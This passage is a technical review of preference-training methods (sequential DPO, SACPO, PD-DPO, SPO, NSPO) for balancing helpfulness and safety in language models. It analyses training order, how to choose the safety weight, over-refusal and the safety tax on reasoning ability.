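| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 14.071 (95.6%) | 16.930 (95.9%) | 13.184 (95.4%) | 15.389 |
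| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 0.622 (67.3%) | 1.230 (57.4%) | 1.575 (58.7%) | 1.383 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions | 8.195 (85.1%) | 15.114 (87.8%) | 15.745 (87.9%) | 14.347 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.331 (82.4%) | 13.114 (84.1%) | 13.572 (86.0%) | 12.802 |

For every objective, accuracy differs by no more than 4 points between the two orders. In six of the eight cases, accuracy is slightly higher when the objective is trained second, and the average advantage across all eight is a little over 1 point. Adding a second objective has a much larger effect than the order, lowering accuracy by as much as 10.7 points for helpfulness on HH-RLHF. Helpfulness ends up almost as low when it is trained second as when it is trained first, which suggests that forgetting may not explain the loss.

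The prediction is also fairly accurate, with 13 of the 16 final margins within 15% of it. The orders differ most in absolute terms on harmlessness for PKU-SafeRLHF, where the margins are so high that the DPO loss is nearly flat and differs little between them.

The results could agree in this way even if the runs did not reach their optima. Every run starts with implicit rewards of zero. If training then changes the network only slightly, the second run has about the same effect whichever model it starts from, so the order of the runs makes little difference even when both stop early. A single pass with a fairly strong penalty may keep the changes small enough for this to hold. It is less likely to hold for longer runs with a smaller β, like those of Wachi and colleagues.

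### Changes that averages hide

The researchers also tracked individual pairs, using the average log-probability per token so that long responses would not dominate. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin rose for 39.3% of pairs and fell for the rest. It fell most for the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident, and did not change on average for the least confident quarter. On UltraFeedback, the margin rose for about 80% of pairs, with the largest gains in the most confident quarter.

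In other cases, margins rose on some pairs and fell on others. Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF is the clearest example. When harmlessness training followed, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Large gains on some pairs raised the average even though the margins on many others fell. A developer who tracked only the average margin would have concluded that helpfulness had improved.

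### Gradient conflict as an explanation

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* suggests that forgetting is not mainly caused by the two objectives pulling the network's weights in opposite directions, although this is a common explanation. It compares the gradients of the two objectives during the second run, where a cosine of −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 would mean that the gradients are at right angles. The averages for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028. The second run's total change to the adapter was also almost at right angles to the adapter from the first run. The researchers point instead to gradual drift, unequal signal strength or the absence of the first dataset during the second run as possible causes. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of examples.

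There are reasons to give it even less weight. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise specific to those examples, so gradients from two batches of the same objective could also have a cosine near zero. Without that comparison, a cosine near zero does not rule out conflict. The adapter result is weaker still. LoRA normally starts half of its matrices from random values, and at the study's settings those values have a combined length of about 48.9. The reported lengths after the first step range from 48.8 to 49.4, so the first adapter is almost entirely its random starting point. Moving at right angles to it therefore reveals little about helpfulness or safety.

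On HH-RLHF, the models' behavior shows a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%.

### A case where the last step dominates

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view of gradients and treats conflict between them as the central problem. Its baseline runs with plain DPO also suggest that order has a large effect. Lin and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on PKU-SafeRLHF for safety and UltraFeedback for helpfulness, then measured how often it responded harmlessly to dangerous requests and how often a judge preferred its answers on ordinary instructions. *OrthAlign* prints the helpfulness-first scores for both orders, apparently by mistake, since its safety-first average, 64.4, is the mean of the two safety-first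 scores in the table below. Those two scores come from *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), which repeats the other three rows from *OrthAlign*. The two papers therefore count as one experiment on this point.

| Training with DPO | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
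| Safety, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Each objective scored higher when it was trained last, by 19 points for safety and 10 for helpfulness. Before any preference training, 46.7% of the model's responses were harmless. Helpfulness training lowered the share of harmless responses by 8 points when it came first, but by 34 points when it followed safety training.

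The cause is hard to identify. Lin and colleagues list their training settings without giving β, so readers cannot confirm that the penalties matched. Their formula for DPO uses the initial model as the reference. If the second run kept that reference rather than the first run's model, then in theory the last objective should dominate. Interference is also plausible, because UltraFeedback consists mostly of ordinary requests and its pairs do little to preserve refusals of dangerous ones. Training was also more aggressive than in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, with three passes through the data at twice the learning rate.

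Lin and colleagues propose OrthAlign, a method that limits the second step to weight changes that should matter little for the first objective. When safety came second instead of first, the share of harmless responses rose from 88.1% to 92.7%, but the helpfulness win rate fell from 71.1% to 61.9%. They call the method robust to order because the average of the two scores barely changed, from 79.6 to 77.3. That average is a poor test of whether order matters, since a gain in one score can cancel a loss in the other. Even for plain DPO, the averages for the two orders differ by only 4 points.

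### Differences between single runs

Most of these comparisons rest on one run in each order, and single runs can differ for reasons unrelated to order. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) illustrates this risk in a related question, the order of examples within one run. It compared four arrangements of the supervised fine-tuning data, such as harmless requests first or refusals first, to find which gave the best separation between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. Random order was best in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give. The training software had reshuffled the examples, so the arrangement of the files did not determine the order used in training.

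Two of their DPO runs on a Llama model nonetheless refused harmless prompts at very different rates. The run with harmless examples first in its file refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and 94.9% of harmful ones. The run with harmful examples first refused 74.8% of harmless prompts and 89.3% of harmful ones. Zbib and colleagues attribute the difference to a fragile configuration rather than to order, since they did not control the actual training order and used only one seed.

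### Matched penalties and repeated runs

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) is a better-controlled test, with three seeds and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both steps used the same β, either 0.05 or 0.1, and the second step used the first step's model as its reference. The models acted as agents with simulated tools on 144 tasks, such as updating a patient's medication or freeing disk space. Safety here mostly means avoiding careless actions on legitimate requests, for example by asking for a missing dosage instead of guessing it. Plaut trained the models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. One language model scored the training examples and a different one scored the results, so a model could not succeed just by learning one judge's habits.

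Plaut measures how much of the first step survives the second. For safety, the measure is

(safety after both steps − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that helpfulness training did not reduce safety at all, and 0 means that it erased the safety gain. The average was 0.84 at both values of β. When helpfulness training came first, the corresponding figure for how much of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training was only 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1.

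Both orders end near the model trained only for safety, so the effect of order is smaller than it looks. When safety training comes first, the final model's safety score is 16% of the way from the safety-only model's score to the helpfulness-only model's. When safety training comes second, the final model's helpfulness score is 4% to 11% of the way. The two scores use different scales, but they can be roughly compared because safety rose approximately linearly as helpfulness fell across all the trained models (R² = 0.77). On that rough basis, the two orders differ by about a tenth of the distance between the single-objective models. Individual models vary more. For example, Phi 4 at β = 0.05 kept 40% of its helpfulness gain after safety training.

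Plaut points out that the KL penalty cannot explain why safety lasted, since the same penalty had allowed a large change in the first step. A stronger safety signal could explain it even if order had no effect. With equal penalties, the theoretical result of either sequence is proportional to π_ref·exp((r + g)/β), so if differences in safety (g) are much larger than differences in helpfulness (r), safety dominates in either order. The models also had more room to improve on safety. Before training, the three models that supplied training examples scored between 2.17 and 2.69 out of 3 for helpfulness, but only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety.

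Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out. Joint training on the same pairs would help separate these explanations, because it would show where the balance between helpfulness and safety lies when neither objective comes first. Plaut trained models on both goals at once, and they fell on the same line as the others. But those runs cannot serve as that comparison, because they used a separate, much smaller set of pairs, ranked by the average of the two scores.

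## Choosing the weight on safety

SACPO solves the constrained problem only when the safety step uses the right weight, λ*. The procedure does not find λ*, so the developer must choose λ, and Wachi and colleagues say that how to optimize it is unresolved. In their experiments, they fixed β, tried a wide range of values for β/λ and reported all the results, without specifying a threshold b that a model had to meet.

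They considered adjusting λ during training, as Safe RLHF does, but decided against it. Each adjustment needs a new estimate of the model's safety, and such estimates are noisy for free-form text. With DPO, each adjustment also needs another round of training.

### Searching by repeated training

In theory, the weight λ is easy to search for because average safety never falls as λ rises. With exact training, average safety rises at a rate equal to the variance of the safety scores among the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Raising λ therefore has a large effect while the model still mixes safe and unsafe answers, and very little once nearly all its answers are equally safe.

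The three-response example, with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, shows how much different weights on safety reduce the helpfulness objective. The last column gives this drop relative to the helpfulness-aligned model.

| λ | Average safety | Average reward | Helpfulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.569 | 1.742 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 1.198 | 0.474 |
| 1.195 (λ*) | 0.500 | 1.102 | 0.649 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 1.220 |
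| 4 | 0.998 | 0.805 | 1.523 |

A developer who tried only weights of 1, 2 and 4 would have to choose 2, and would lose almost twice as much helpfulness as necessary. Halving the interval between 1 and 2, and then halving it again, gives weights of 1.5 and 1.25. Average safety at these weights is 0.69 and 0.54, so two more safety runs bring the model close to the threshold.

The λ sweep in the SACPO experiment showed a similar pattern. With DPO in both steps, harmlessness stopped improving after λ = 4, while helpfulness kept falling. Testing each extra value of λ requires another safety training run, which takes little compute for a 7-billion-parameter model but would take a lot for a much larger one.

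Measuring safety precisely enough can be harder than the training. In the example, the model's scores at λ* have a standard deviation of 0.87. The SACPO evaluation used 83 red-team prompts. An average over that many responses would have a standard error of about 0.095, which means an uncertainty of about 0.13 in λ. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 1,900 responses. A developer who picks the smallest weight that passes is also likely to pick one that passed by luck, so they should test the chosen model again on new prompts.

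### Why comparisons cannot locate the threshold

A more basic limitation is that comparisons, as with rewards, determine g only up to a term k(x) that depends on the prompt alone. Adding k(x) changes no preference, so each λ still produces the same model, but it shifts every model's average safety by the average of k(x).

In the three-response example, the safety scores are (−1, 1, 1). Adding or subtracting 2 gives (1, 3, 3) and (−3, −1, −1), which predict the same comparisons, so a developer could not determine which set is correct even from unlimited comparisons. With a threshold of 0.5, the original scores give λ* = 1.195. Under the higher scores, the helpfulness-aligned model already has an average safety of 1.43, so λ* is zero and the safety step is unnecessary. Under the lower scores, no model can reach the threshold.

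A relative limit, like the one Huang and colleagues use, avoids the problem because k(x) cancels when two models answer the same prompts. Comparisons can therefore support a requirement such as "two points safer than the reference model", but they cannot show whether that is safe enough.

The unit of g also depends on the annotators, because the Bradley-Terry model fits larger differences when they pick the safer response more consistently. If a developer replaces single labels with majority votes, the labels become more consistent, the fitted differences grow, and the same λ puts more weight on safety. A value of λ that worked on one dataset is therefore only a starting point for another.

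Fixing the zero point takes absolute judgments, such as the safe-or-unsafe labels behind Safe RLHF's cost model.

With scores from such a cost model, a developer can estimate λ* before running the safety step. They sample several responses to each prompt from π_r, weight each one by exp(λg/β), and take the weighted average of g. This predicts the average safety of the exact solution for any λ. Huang and colleagues also find the multiplier before training the language model, using trained reward and cost models. The sampling estimate becomes unreliable when λ is large relative to β. At β/λ = 0.025, a response that scores one point higher gets e⁴⁰ times the weight, so a single sample can determine the average. Training may also miss the exact solution, so the final model still needs testing.

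### Whether a single weight can be enough

Another objection is that the constrained problem may not be solvable with any fixed λ, even if the developer knows λ*. Reinforcement learning researchers call the belief that a fixed weight is always enough the scalarization fallacy. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that a single combined reward can always be maximized without randomness, but a constrained problem may require a policy that chooses at random between actions. The exception is a threshold so extreme that one reward dominates.

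*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example that can be translated into prompts. Suppose three quarters of prompts are risky. On these, complying earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, and refusing earns 0 for both. On the remaining prompts, every response earns 1 for both. The average safety score must be at least 0.

The best policy complies with one third of the risky prompts, which makes the average safety zero and the average reward 0.5. But under the combined score r + λg, complying with a risky prompt scores 1 − λ and refusing scores 0. If λ is below 1, the best policy always complies, and its average safety is −0.5. If λ is above 1, it always refuses, and its average reward is only 0.25. At λ* = 1, every policy gets the same combined score, so maximizing that score may not return the policy that complies with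 one third of the risky prompts.

Wachi and colleagues mention the fallacy and then assume the Slater condition. That condition alone doesn't remove the problem, since the example satisfies it. Always refusing gives an average safety of 0.25, which is above the threshold. The KL penalty removes the problem because it is strictly convex, so for β above zero the combined objective has exactly one maximizer for each λ. Strong duality guarantees that the constrained optimum maximizes the objective at λ*, so optimizing at λ* must return the constrained optimum.

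If the reference model complies with half of the risky prompts, the penalized solution complies with a fraction σ((1 − λ)/β) of them. This fraction equals one third when λ = 1 + β·log 2, which is about 1.07 for β = 0.1. The penalty turns the sudden switch at λ = 1 into a gradual one, but a small β leaves it steep. With β = 0.1, compliance falls from 90% to 10% as λ goes from 0.78 to 1.22. With β = 0.01, the same fall happens between 0.978 and 1.022, so a sweep over 1, 2, 4 and 10 would miss nearly all the useful values. The fallacy therefore does not apply to SACPO in the ideal case, but a weak penalty can make the correct λ very hard to find.

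Each exact model in a sweep is the best possible model for a threshold equal to its own average safety. If another model were at least as safe and scored higher on the helpfulness objective, it would also score higher on the combined objective. A developer can therefore train several models and decide on the threshold afterwards.

These results are about probability distributions, not neural networks with limited capacity. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) note in *Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment* that the constrained problem may not be convex when written in terms of a model's parameters, in which case there may be no weight that gives the best available model. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that their method, which alternates between training the language model for the current λ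 and updating λ, finds an optimal constrained model up to a gap that depends on what the network can represent.

### Learning the weight with PD-DPO

Primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), the method of Du and colleagues, searches for λ without training reward or cost models. It uses a cost c, the negative of g, and requires the average cost to be at most zero. The procedure is:

1. Train a model for helpfulness with ordinary DPO.
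2. Choose a starting weight, λ_1.
3. Train a model on the safety comparisons, using a loss that contains the current weight and the helpfulness-aligned model.
4. Sample responses from the new model and ask annotators several times whether each one is unsafe.
5. Convert the answers into an estimate of average cost. Raise λ if the estimate is above zero and lower it if it is below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for K rounds. The final output is a mixture that picks one of the K models at random.

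The binary labels in step 4 set the zero point of the cost scale, which comparisons alone cannot do. Du and colleagues assume that annotators label a response of cost c unsafe with probability σ(c). If they label it unsafe 7 times out of 10, its estimated cost is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

They prove that the mixture's loss of helpfulness and its violation of the limit both approach zero given enough rounds, enough labels, and preference data that covers the relevant responses. The error from the search shrinks with the number of rounds, K, in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, each with its own safety run. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes the dependence on the original data's coverage by adding a bonus for exploring poorly covered responses.

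The labeling step is the least practical part. If the true chance of an unsafe label is 1%, ten annotators will all say "safe" about 90% of the time, and the formula then gives a cost of minus infinity. The proof avoids this by assuming very many labels per response. If costs can be as high as 5, its error bound is meaningful only with more than 22,000. A developer would need a different estimator, such as a cost model trained on the labels, but PD-DPO was meant to avoid training a cost model.

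### The same loss as SACPO

PD-DPO's second loss looks different from SACPO's because it contains three models. For a pair in which y_s is the safer response and y_u the less safe one, it is −log σ(m), where

m = (1/λ)·[d(y_u) − d(y_s)] and d(y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Both terms of d(y) contain log π_ref(y|x), with opposite signs, so it cancels, as it does in MODPO's loss, and leaves

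m = (β/λ)·log(π_θ(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − (β/λ)·log(π_θ(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x))

For any fixed λ, this loss equals that of SACPO's safety step on every pair and for every model. The theoretical version of PD-DPO also restricts training to models whose implied rewards and costs stay within set limits, but Du and colleagues left these restrictions out of their experiments.

PD-DPO's contribution is therefore the search for λ, which the first version of the paper did not test. Du and colleagues fixed λ at 5 to save computation. With β = 0.1, this is SACPO's safety step with a penalty of 0.02, within the range that Wachi and colleagues had already tried.

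### What explains the differences in results

That first experiment started from Alpaca-7B and used PKU-SafeRLHF. Du and colleagues compared PD-DPO with SafeDPO and with the third and final Safe RLHF model. They evaluated the models with GPT-4 and with the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. PD-DPO was the most helpful, and it was more harmless than Alpaca-7B but less harmless than the Safe RLHF model, which needs too much memory to train on the single 96-gigabyte GPU they used. Because PD-DPO uses the same loss as SACPO's safety step, these results are further evidence about that step.

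A revised version of the paper adds a direct comparison. With a fixed λ, PD-DPO was about level with P-SACPO, the variant of SACPO that averages model weights, and a version that adjusts λ improved on the fixed one. Any gap between fixed-λ PD-DPO and SACPO itself must come from λ or from how the researchers ran the training. Their settings differ considerably:

| Setting | SACPO | PD-DPO, first version | PD-DPO, revised, fixed λ | PD-DPO, revised, adaptive λ |
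|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs per GPU in each update | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The number of updates differs even more. With about 27,000 pairs, SACPO would make roughly 320 updates per step if it used all eight GPUs of its workstation. The first version of PD-DPO, on one GPU, would make about 17,000, though at a twentieth of the learning rate.

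The model's starting parameters could also matter. SACPO's safety step starts from π_r, but a run with the same loss can also start from π_ref, and PD-DPO's published tables of settings do not list a starting point. A run from π_ref would have to recover helpfulness through the safety pairs alone, so it could end up less helpful on ordinary prompts.

The adaptive version starts at λ = 2 with a maximum of 10, and uses a window of 128 cost estimates and a cost threshold of 1.495. Its improvement over the fixed version is hard to attribute to the adjustment, because it also used twice as many pairs per GPU in each update and may simply have reached a better weight. A run with λ fixed at the adaptive version's final value and all other settings equal would separate these explanations.

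Another experiment in the revised paper shows why a weight chosen for one helpfulness step does not transfer to another. Du and colleagues kept λ at 3 and reduced the helpfulness data.

| Share of helpfulness data | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 11.51 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 11.76 | −0.40 |
| 1% | 12.12 | −0.69 |

They attribute the loss of helpfulness to less accurate reward information from the first step, but that does not by itself explain why the models also became safer. A likely reason is that a first step with little data changes the model less, so its implicit reward is weaker and the same λ gives safety more influence. Stopping the helpfulness step halfway, as in the earlier example, had the same result. A developer who changes the helpfulness data should therefore choose λ again.

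### How far a bound on λ* helps

Du and colleagues criticize SACPO's performance guarantees because they contain the difference between the chosen weight and λ*, which SACPO has no means of reducing. They say that this error can be unbounded. Strictly, Wachi and colleagues do bound it, since they assume that the chosen weight lies in the same range as λ*, from zero to the limit that follows from the Slater condition:

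Λ = (R(π*) − R(π_safe))/ξ

Here R is the helpfulness objective, π* is the constrained optimum and π_safe is the cautious model. But the criticism is right in practice, because the error in λ appears inside an exponential. With β = 0.1 and scores of up to 2, an error of 0.1 in λ can multiply the guarantee's error terms by e⁴, or about 55.

The formula for Λ also contains R(π*), which nobody knows before solving the problem. A slightly looser bound avoids this. No model scores higher on the helpfulness objective than π_r, and the earlier identity gives R(π_r) − R(π_safe) = β·KL(π_safe ‖ π_r). Therefore

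λ* ≤ β·KL(π_safe ‖ π_r)/ξ

A developer can estimate the divergence by sampling from the cautious model, without knowing the reward. In the three-response example, a cautious model that always refuses yields a bound of 6.3, while one that never gives the harmful answer but otherwise keeps the proportions of π_r yields 3.1. The true value is 1.195. The bound can serve as the upper end of a sweep, and a more helpful cautious model makes it tighter, but it does not determine where in that range to stop. Computing it also requires the same absolute safety scores as the search, because the bound depends on ξ, the margin above the threshold.

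PD-DPO needs a similar bound. Its guarantee assumes that the developer knows a number ρ at least as large as this kind of ratio, and the algorithm keeps λ between zero and 2ρ. The method therefore needs an upper limit on λ*, although Du and colleagues say that it needs no prior knowledge of the optimal solution. Given that limit, PD-DPO can measure the model's safety and correct the weight itself, which is an advantage over SACPO, which leaves both to the developer.

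## Protecting helpfulness during the safety step

Even with the right weight on safety, the safety step can in practice lose more helpfulness than the optimum requires, because the penalty that keeps the model close to π_r acts only through the safety pairs. Some methods therefore add further protection. Sequential Preference Optimization (SPO) adjusts the loss on each safety pair according to how helpful the two responses are. Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) limits how training can change the network's weights.

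### A margin for helpfulness

SACPO maximizes helpfulness within a limit on safety. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, turn this around. When helpfulness comes first, their second step maximizes average safety, E[g], under two limits: average reward must not fall below a threshold, and the model must stay within a given KL divergence of π_r. Turning both limits into terms of the objective gives

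maximize E[g] + α·E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_r)

Here α is the extra weight on the objective from the first step. The usual exact solution applies, with g + αr as the score, so the best model is proportional to π_r·exp((αr + g)/β). Solving for g gives

g(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_r(y|x)) − α·r(x, y) + a term that depends only on x

The first step's implicit reward takes the place of r. For a safer response y_s and a less safe one y_u, the loss is then

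loss = −log σ(u − α·Δ), where

u = β·log(π_θ(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x)) − β·log(π_θ(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x))

Δ = β·log(π_r(y_s|x)/π_ref(y_s|x)) − β·log(π_r(y_u|x)/π_ref(y_u|x))

Without α·Δ, this is the ordinary DPO loss with π_r as the reference. Δ measures how much more helpful the safer response is, according to the first step. It stays fixed during the safety run, so a developer can compute it once per pair and store it.

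The margin changes how much each pair counts in an update, because a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(α·Δ − u). At the start of the run u is zero, so with α = 0.1 a pair has a weight of 0.50 if its responses are equally helpful. The weight is 0.55 if the safer response is more helpful by 2 points (Δ = 2) and 0.45 if the safer response is less helpful by 2 points (Δ = −2). Pairs on which the two objectives agree therefore count for more than pairs on which they conflict. The margin also moves the target for u. If the safety scores differ by 1 and Δ is −2, the target is 0.8 instead of 1.

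### The same optimum from different penalties

Lou and colleagues compare SPO with plain sequential DPO, which they obtain by setting α to zero. They describe plain sequential DPO as having no constraint that preserves the first objective. But with π_r as its reference, the second run already has one, since the penalty toward π_r also rewards helpfulness. SPO only makes that reward larger. Substituting the first-step solution, π_r ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β), into SPO's optimum gives

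π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(((1 + α)·r(x, y) + g(x, y))/β)

Plain sequential DPO reaches the same model if the helpfulness step uses a penalty strength of β/(1 + α) and the safety step uses β. This corresponds to a safety weight of λ = 1/(1 + α) in SACPO.

Lou and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 0.1 in their main experiment. In theory, this α has the same small effect as lowering the first penalty from 0.1 to 0.091. In the three-response example with β = 1, adding α = 0.1 to plain sequential DPO raises the average reward from 1.198 to 1.240 and lowers the average safety from 0.340 to 0.287. Any larger advantage must come from how finite training behaves.

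With SPO, the order of the steps matters even when training is exact, because the extra weight always goes to earlier objectives. If α is the same in every round, each objective's weight grows by α in every later round. After four rounds with α = 0.1, the weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, from the first objective to the last. Plain sequential DPO could match them by dividing β in each round by that round's weight.

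### The SPO experiment

Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 26,900 response pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. To make the objectives conflict more, they took every pair with one harmless and one harmful response, replaced the harmless one with a fixed one-sentence refusal, and ranked the harmful one as more helpful. They trained on this modified dataset for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, because they expected the refusals to make the model overfit to harmlessness. They made two passes through the data in each step.

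They tested helpfulness on about 2,300 questions from HH-RLHF and 805 from AlpacaEval, and harmlessness on another 2,300 questions from HH-RLHF and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 scored the responses. The table gives, for each other model, the share of questions on which GPT-4 rated SPO's response higher.

| Test set | Size | Sequential DPO | Safe RLHF | DPO, helpfulness only | DPO, safety only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
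| HH-RLHF, helpful | 7B | 81.5% | 77.7% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 7B | 78.0% | 64.9% | 47.7% | 68.6% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 7B | 41.9% | 58.1% | 63.3% | 48.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7B | 40.5% | 55.8% | 65.8% | 46.3% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 13B | 81.5% | 82.8% | 47.2% | 64.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 13B | 81.5% | 74.4% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 13B | 57.5% | 53.1% | 76.1% | 51.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13B | 54.3% | 51.3% | 77.6% | 51.0% |

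At 7B, SPO is much more helpful than sequential DPO but less harmless, a trade-off that a developer could also get by changing the penalties. At 13B, SPO does better than sequential DPO on all four test sets, which a trade-off alone would not explain.

The 13B result is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. *SPO* (2024), the paper's first version, describes the score on the harmlessness tests as an average of three ratings: safety, understanding of the user's intent and quality of language. Lou and colleagues report that the 13B sequential DPO model gave extremely simple but harmless answers, so SPO could win these tests by writing better without being safer. Its lead on PKU-SafeRLHF, 54.3% on 300 questions, is also small enough to be due to chance.

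The sequential DPO runs also appear to have gone wrong. SPO beat sequential DPO on helpfulness more often than it beat the safety-only models (81.5% versus 64.6% on the 7B HH-RLHF test). This suggests that sequential DPO was less helpful than a model with no helpfulness training. With exact training and the same safety penalty, adding a helpfulness step could not make the model less helpful.

### Why a small margin had a large effect

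Lou and colleagues also varied α for the 7B model and scored the results with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Higher scores are better in both rows.

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.42 | 6.53 | 6.82 | 6.93 | 7.05 | 7.13 |
| Harmlessness | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.22 | −0.74 | −1.42 |

Helpfulness increases, as the formula predicts, but nearly all the gain comes between 0 and 0.05, where the theoretical weight on helpfulness rises by only 5%. An exact solution could jump like this only if refusing and answering had almost equal combined scores on most prompts.

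The fixed refusal may explain the jump. It is always the less helpful response in the modified pairs, so the first step can make its implicit reward very low. If Δ were −20 for such a pair, the pair's initial weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.27 with α = 0.05 and to 0.12 with α = 0.1. The refusal is also the preferred response in every safety comparison that includes it, so the DPO loss on these pairs has no minimum. The final model therefore depends on how fast training proceeds and when it stops, and the margin slows training.

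The results of a refusal test fit this explanation. Lou and colleagues gave the 7B models 200 safe questions after each of five passes through the harmlessness data. The model trained with sequential DPO refused 62.5% of them after the first pass and between 30.5% and 46.0% after the later ones. The model trained with SPO refused none after any pass. So the margin prevented a serious failure, but on data the researchers had altered to encourage refusals.

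On the original dataset they trained for harmlessness first, so the margin protected harmlessness instead. SPO beat sequential DPO on 76.9% and 76.2% of questions in the two harmlessness tests, and on 53.1% and 56.3% in the two helpfulness tests. The objective trained first again gained the most, but this time the second objective did not get worse.

The clearest evidence that SPO reduces forgetting comes from an artificial task whose objectives don't conflict. Lou and colleagues created four objectives, each rewarding a different marker at a particular place in the response, and one response could contain all four markers. After training on the objectives in turn, SPO included all four in 50.3% of its responses and sequential DPO in none. Sequential DPO used the last marker 99.7% of the time but the first only 10.7%. SPO's advantage was much smaller on four real qualities from HelpSteer2,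 where it won 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three and 49.4% on the last.

Lou and colleagues did not compare SPO with sequential DPO at the matching penalties. They also did not compare the two methods across several penalties to see which is more helpful at equal safety. Either test would separate the margin's effect on training from its effect on the balance between helpfulness and safety.

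### The safety tax on reasoning

SPO protects only what the first preference dataset measures. Both datasets may leave out some of the model's abilities, such as mathematics and programming. Researchers call the loss of such abilities during preference training an alignment tax, or a safety tax when safety training causes it.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They fine-tuned each of three 32-billion-parameter models on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought. Each cell below gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

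| Safety training | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek 32B | LIMO 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% / 60.4% | 55.6% / 50.7% | 49.5% / 29.5% |
| DirectRefusal | 35.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 34.9% / 1.2% |
| SafeChain | 51.5% / 30.8% | 54.6% / 42.1% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered s1.1-32B's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, compared with 56.3% after SafeChain. The model from which all three were built scores 40.4%, so DirectRefusal removed most or all of the gain from reasoning training. Training on a short fixed thought may have taught the model to think briefly about everything.

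When safety training follows reasoning training, the loss of accuracy varies between models. With SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer, while DeepSeek lost only 1 point and became somewhat safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own output. They still conclude that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable with this order of training, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes inevitable loss in its definition of the safety tax.

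This experiment used supervised fine-tuning on safety examples alone, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. It therefore shows how much damage an unprotected safety step can do, but doesn't measure how much SACPO would do. Here too, though, a DPO safety step protects mathematical ability only indirectly, because safety datasets contain few mathematics problems.

### Updates that leave general inputs unchanged

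Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect general ability by restricting the weight updates themselves. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply a vector of internal activity. Let W be one such matrix, and let the columns of K be the vectors it receives when the model reads general text. Its outputs are WK. If safety training adds a change D to W, the outputs become

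(W + D)·K = WK + DK

They stay the same whenever DK = 0. A change with this property is in the null space of K.

NSPO works as follows:

1. Run the starting model on 1,000 general examples, a mixture of common sense, mathematics and code, and record K for each matrix.
2. Compute K·Kᵀ, which is much smaller than K, and find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general examples use that direction.
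3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and build from them a projection matrix P.
4. During safety training, replace each gradient G with G·P before updating the weights.

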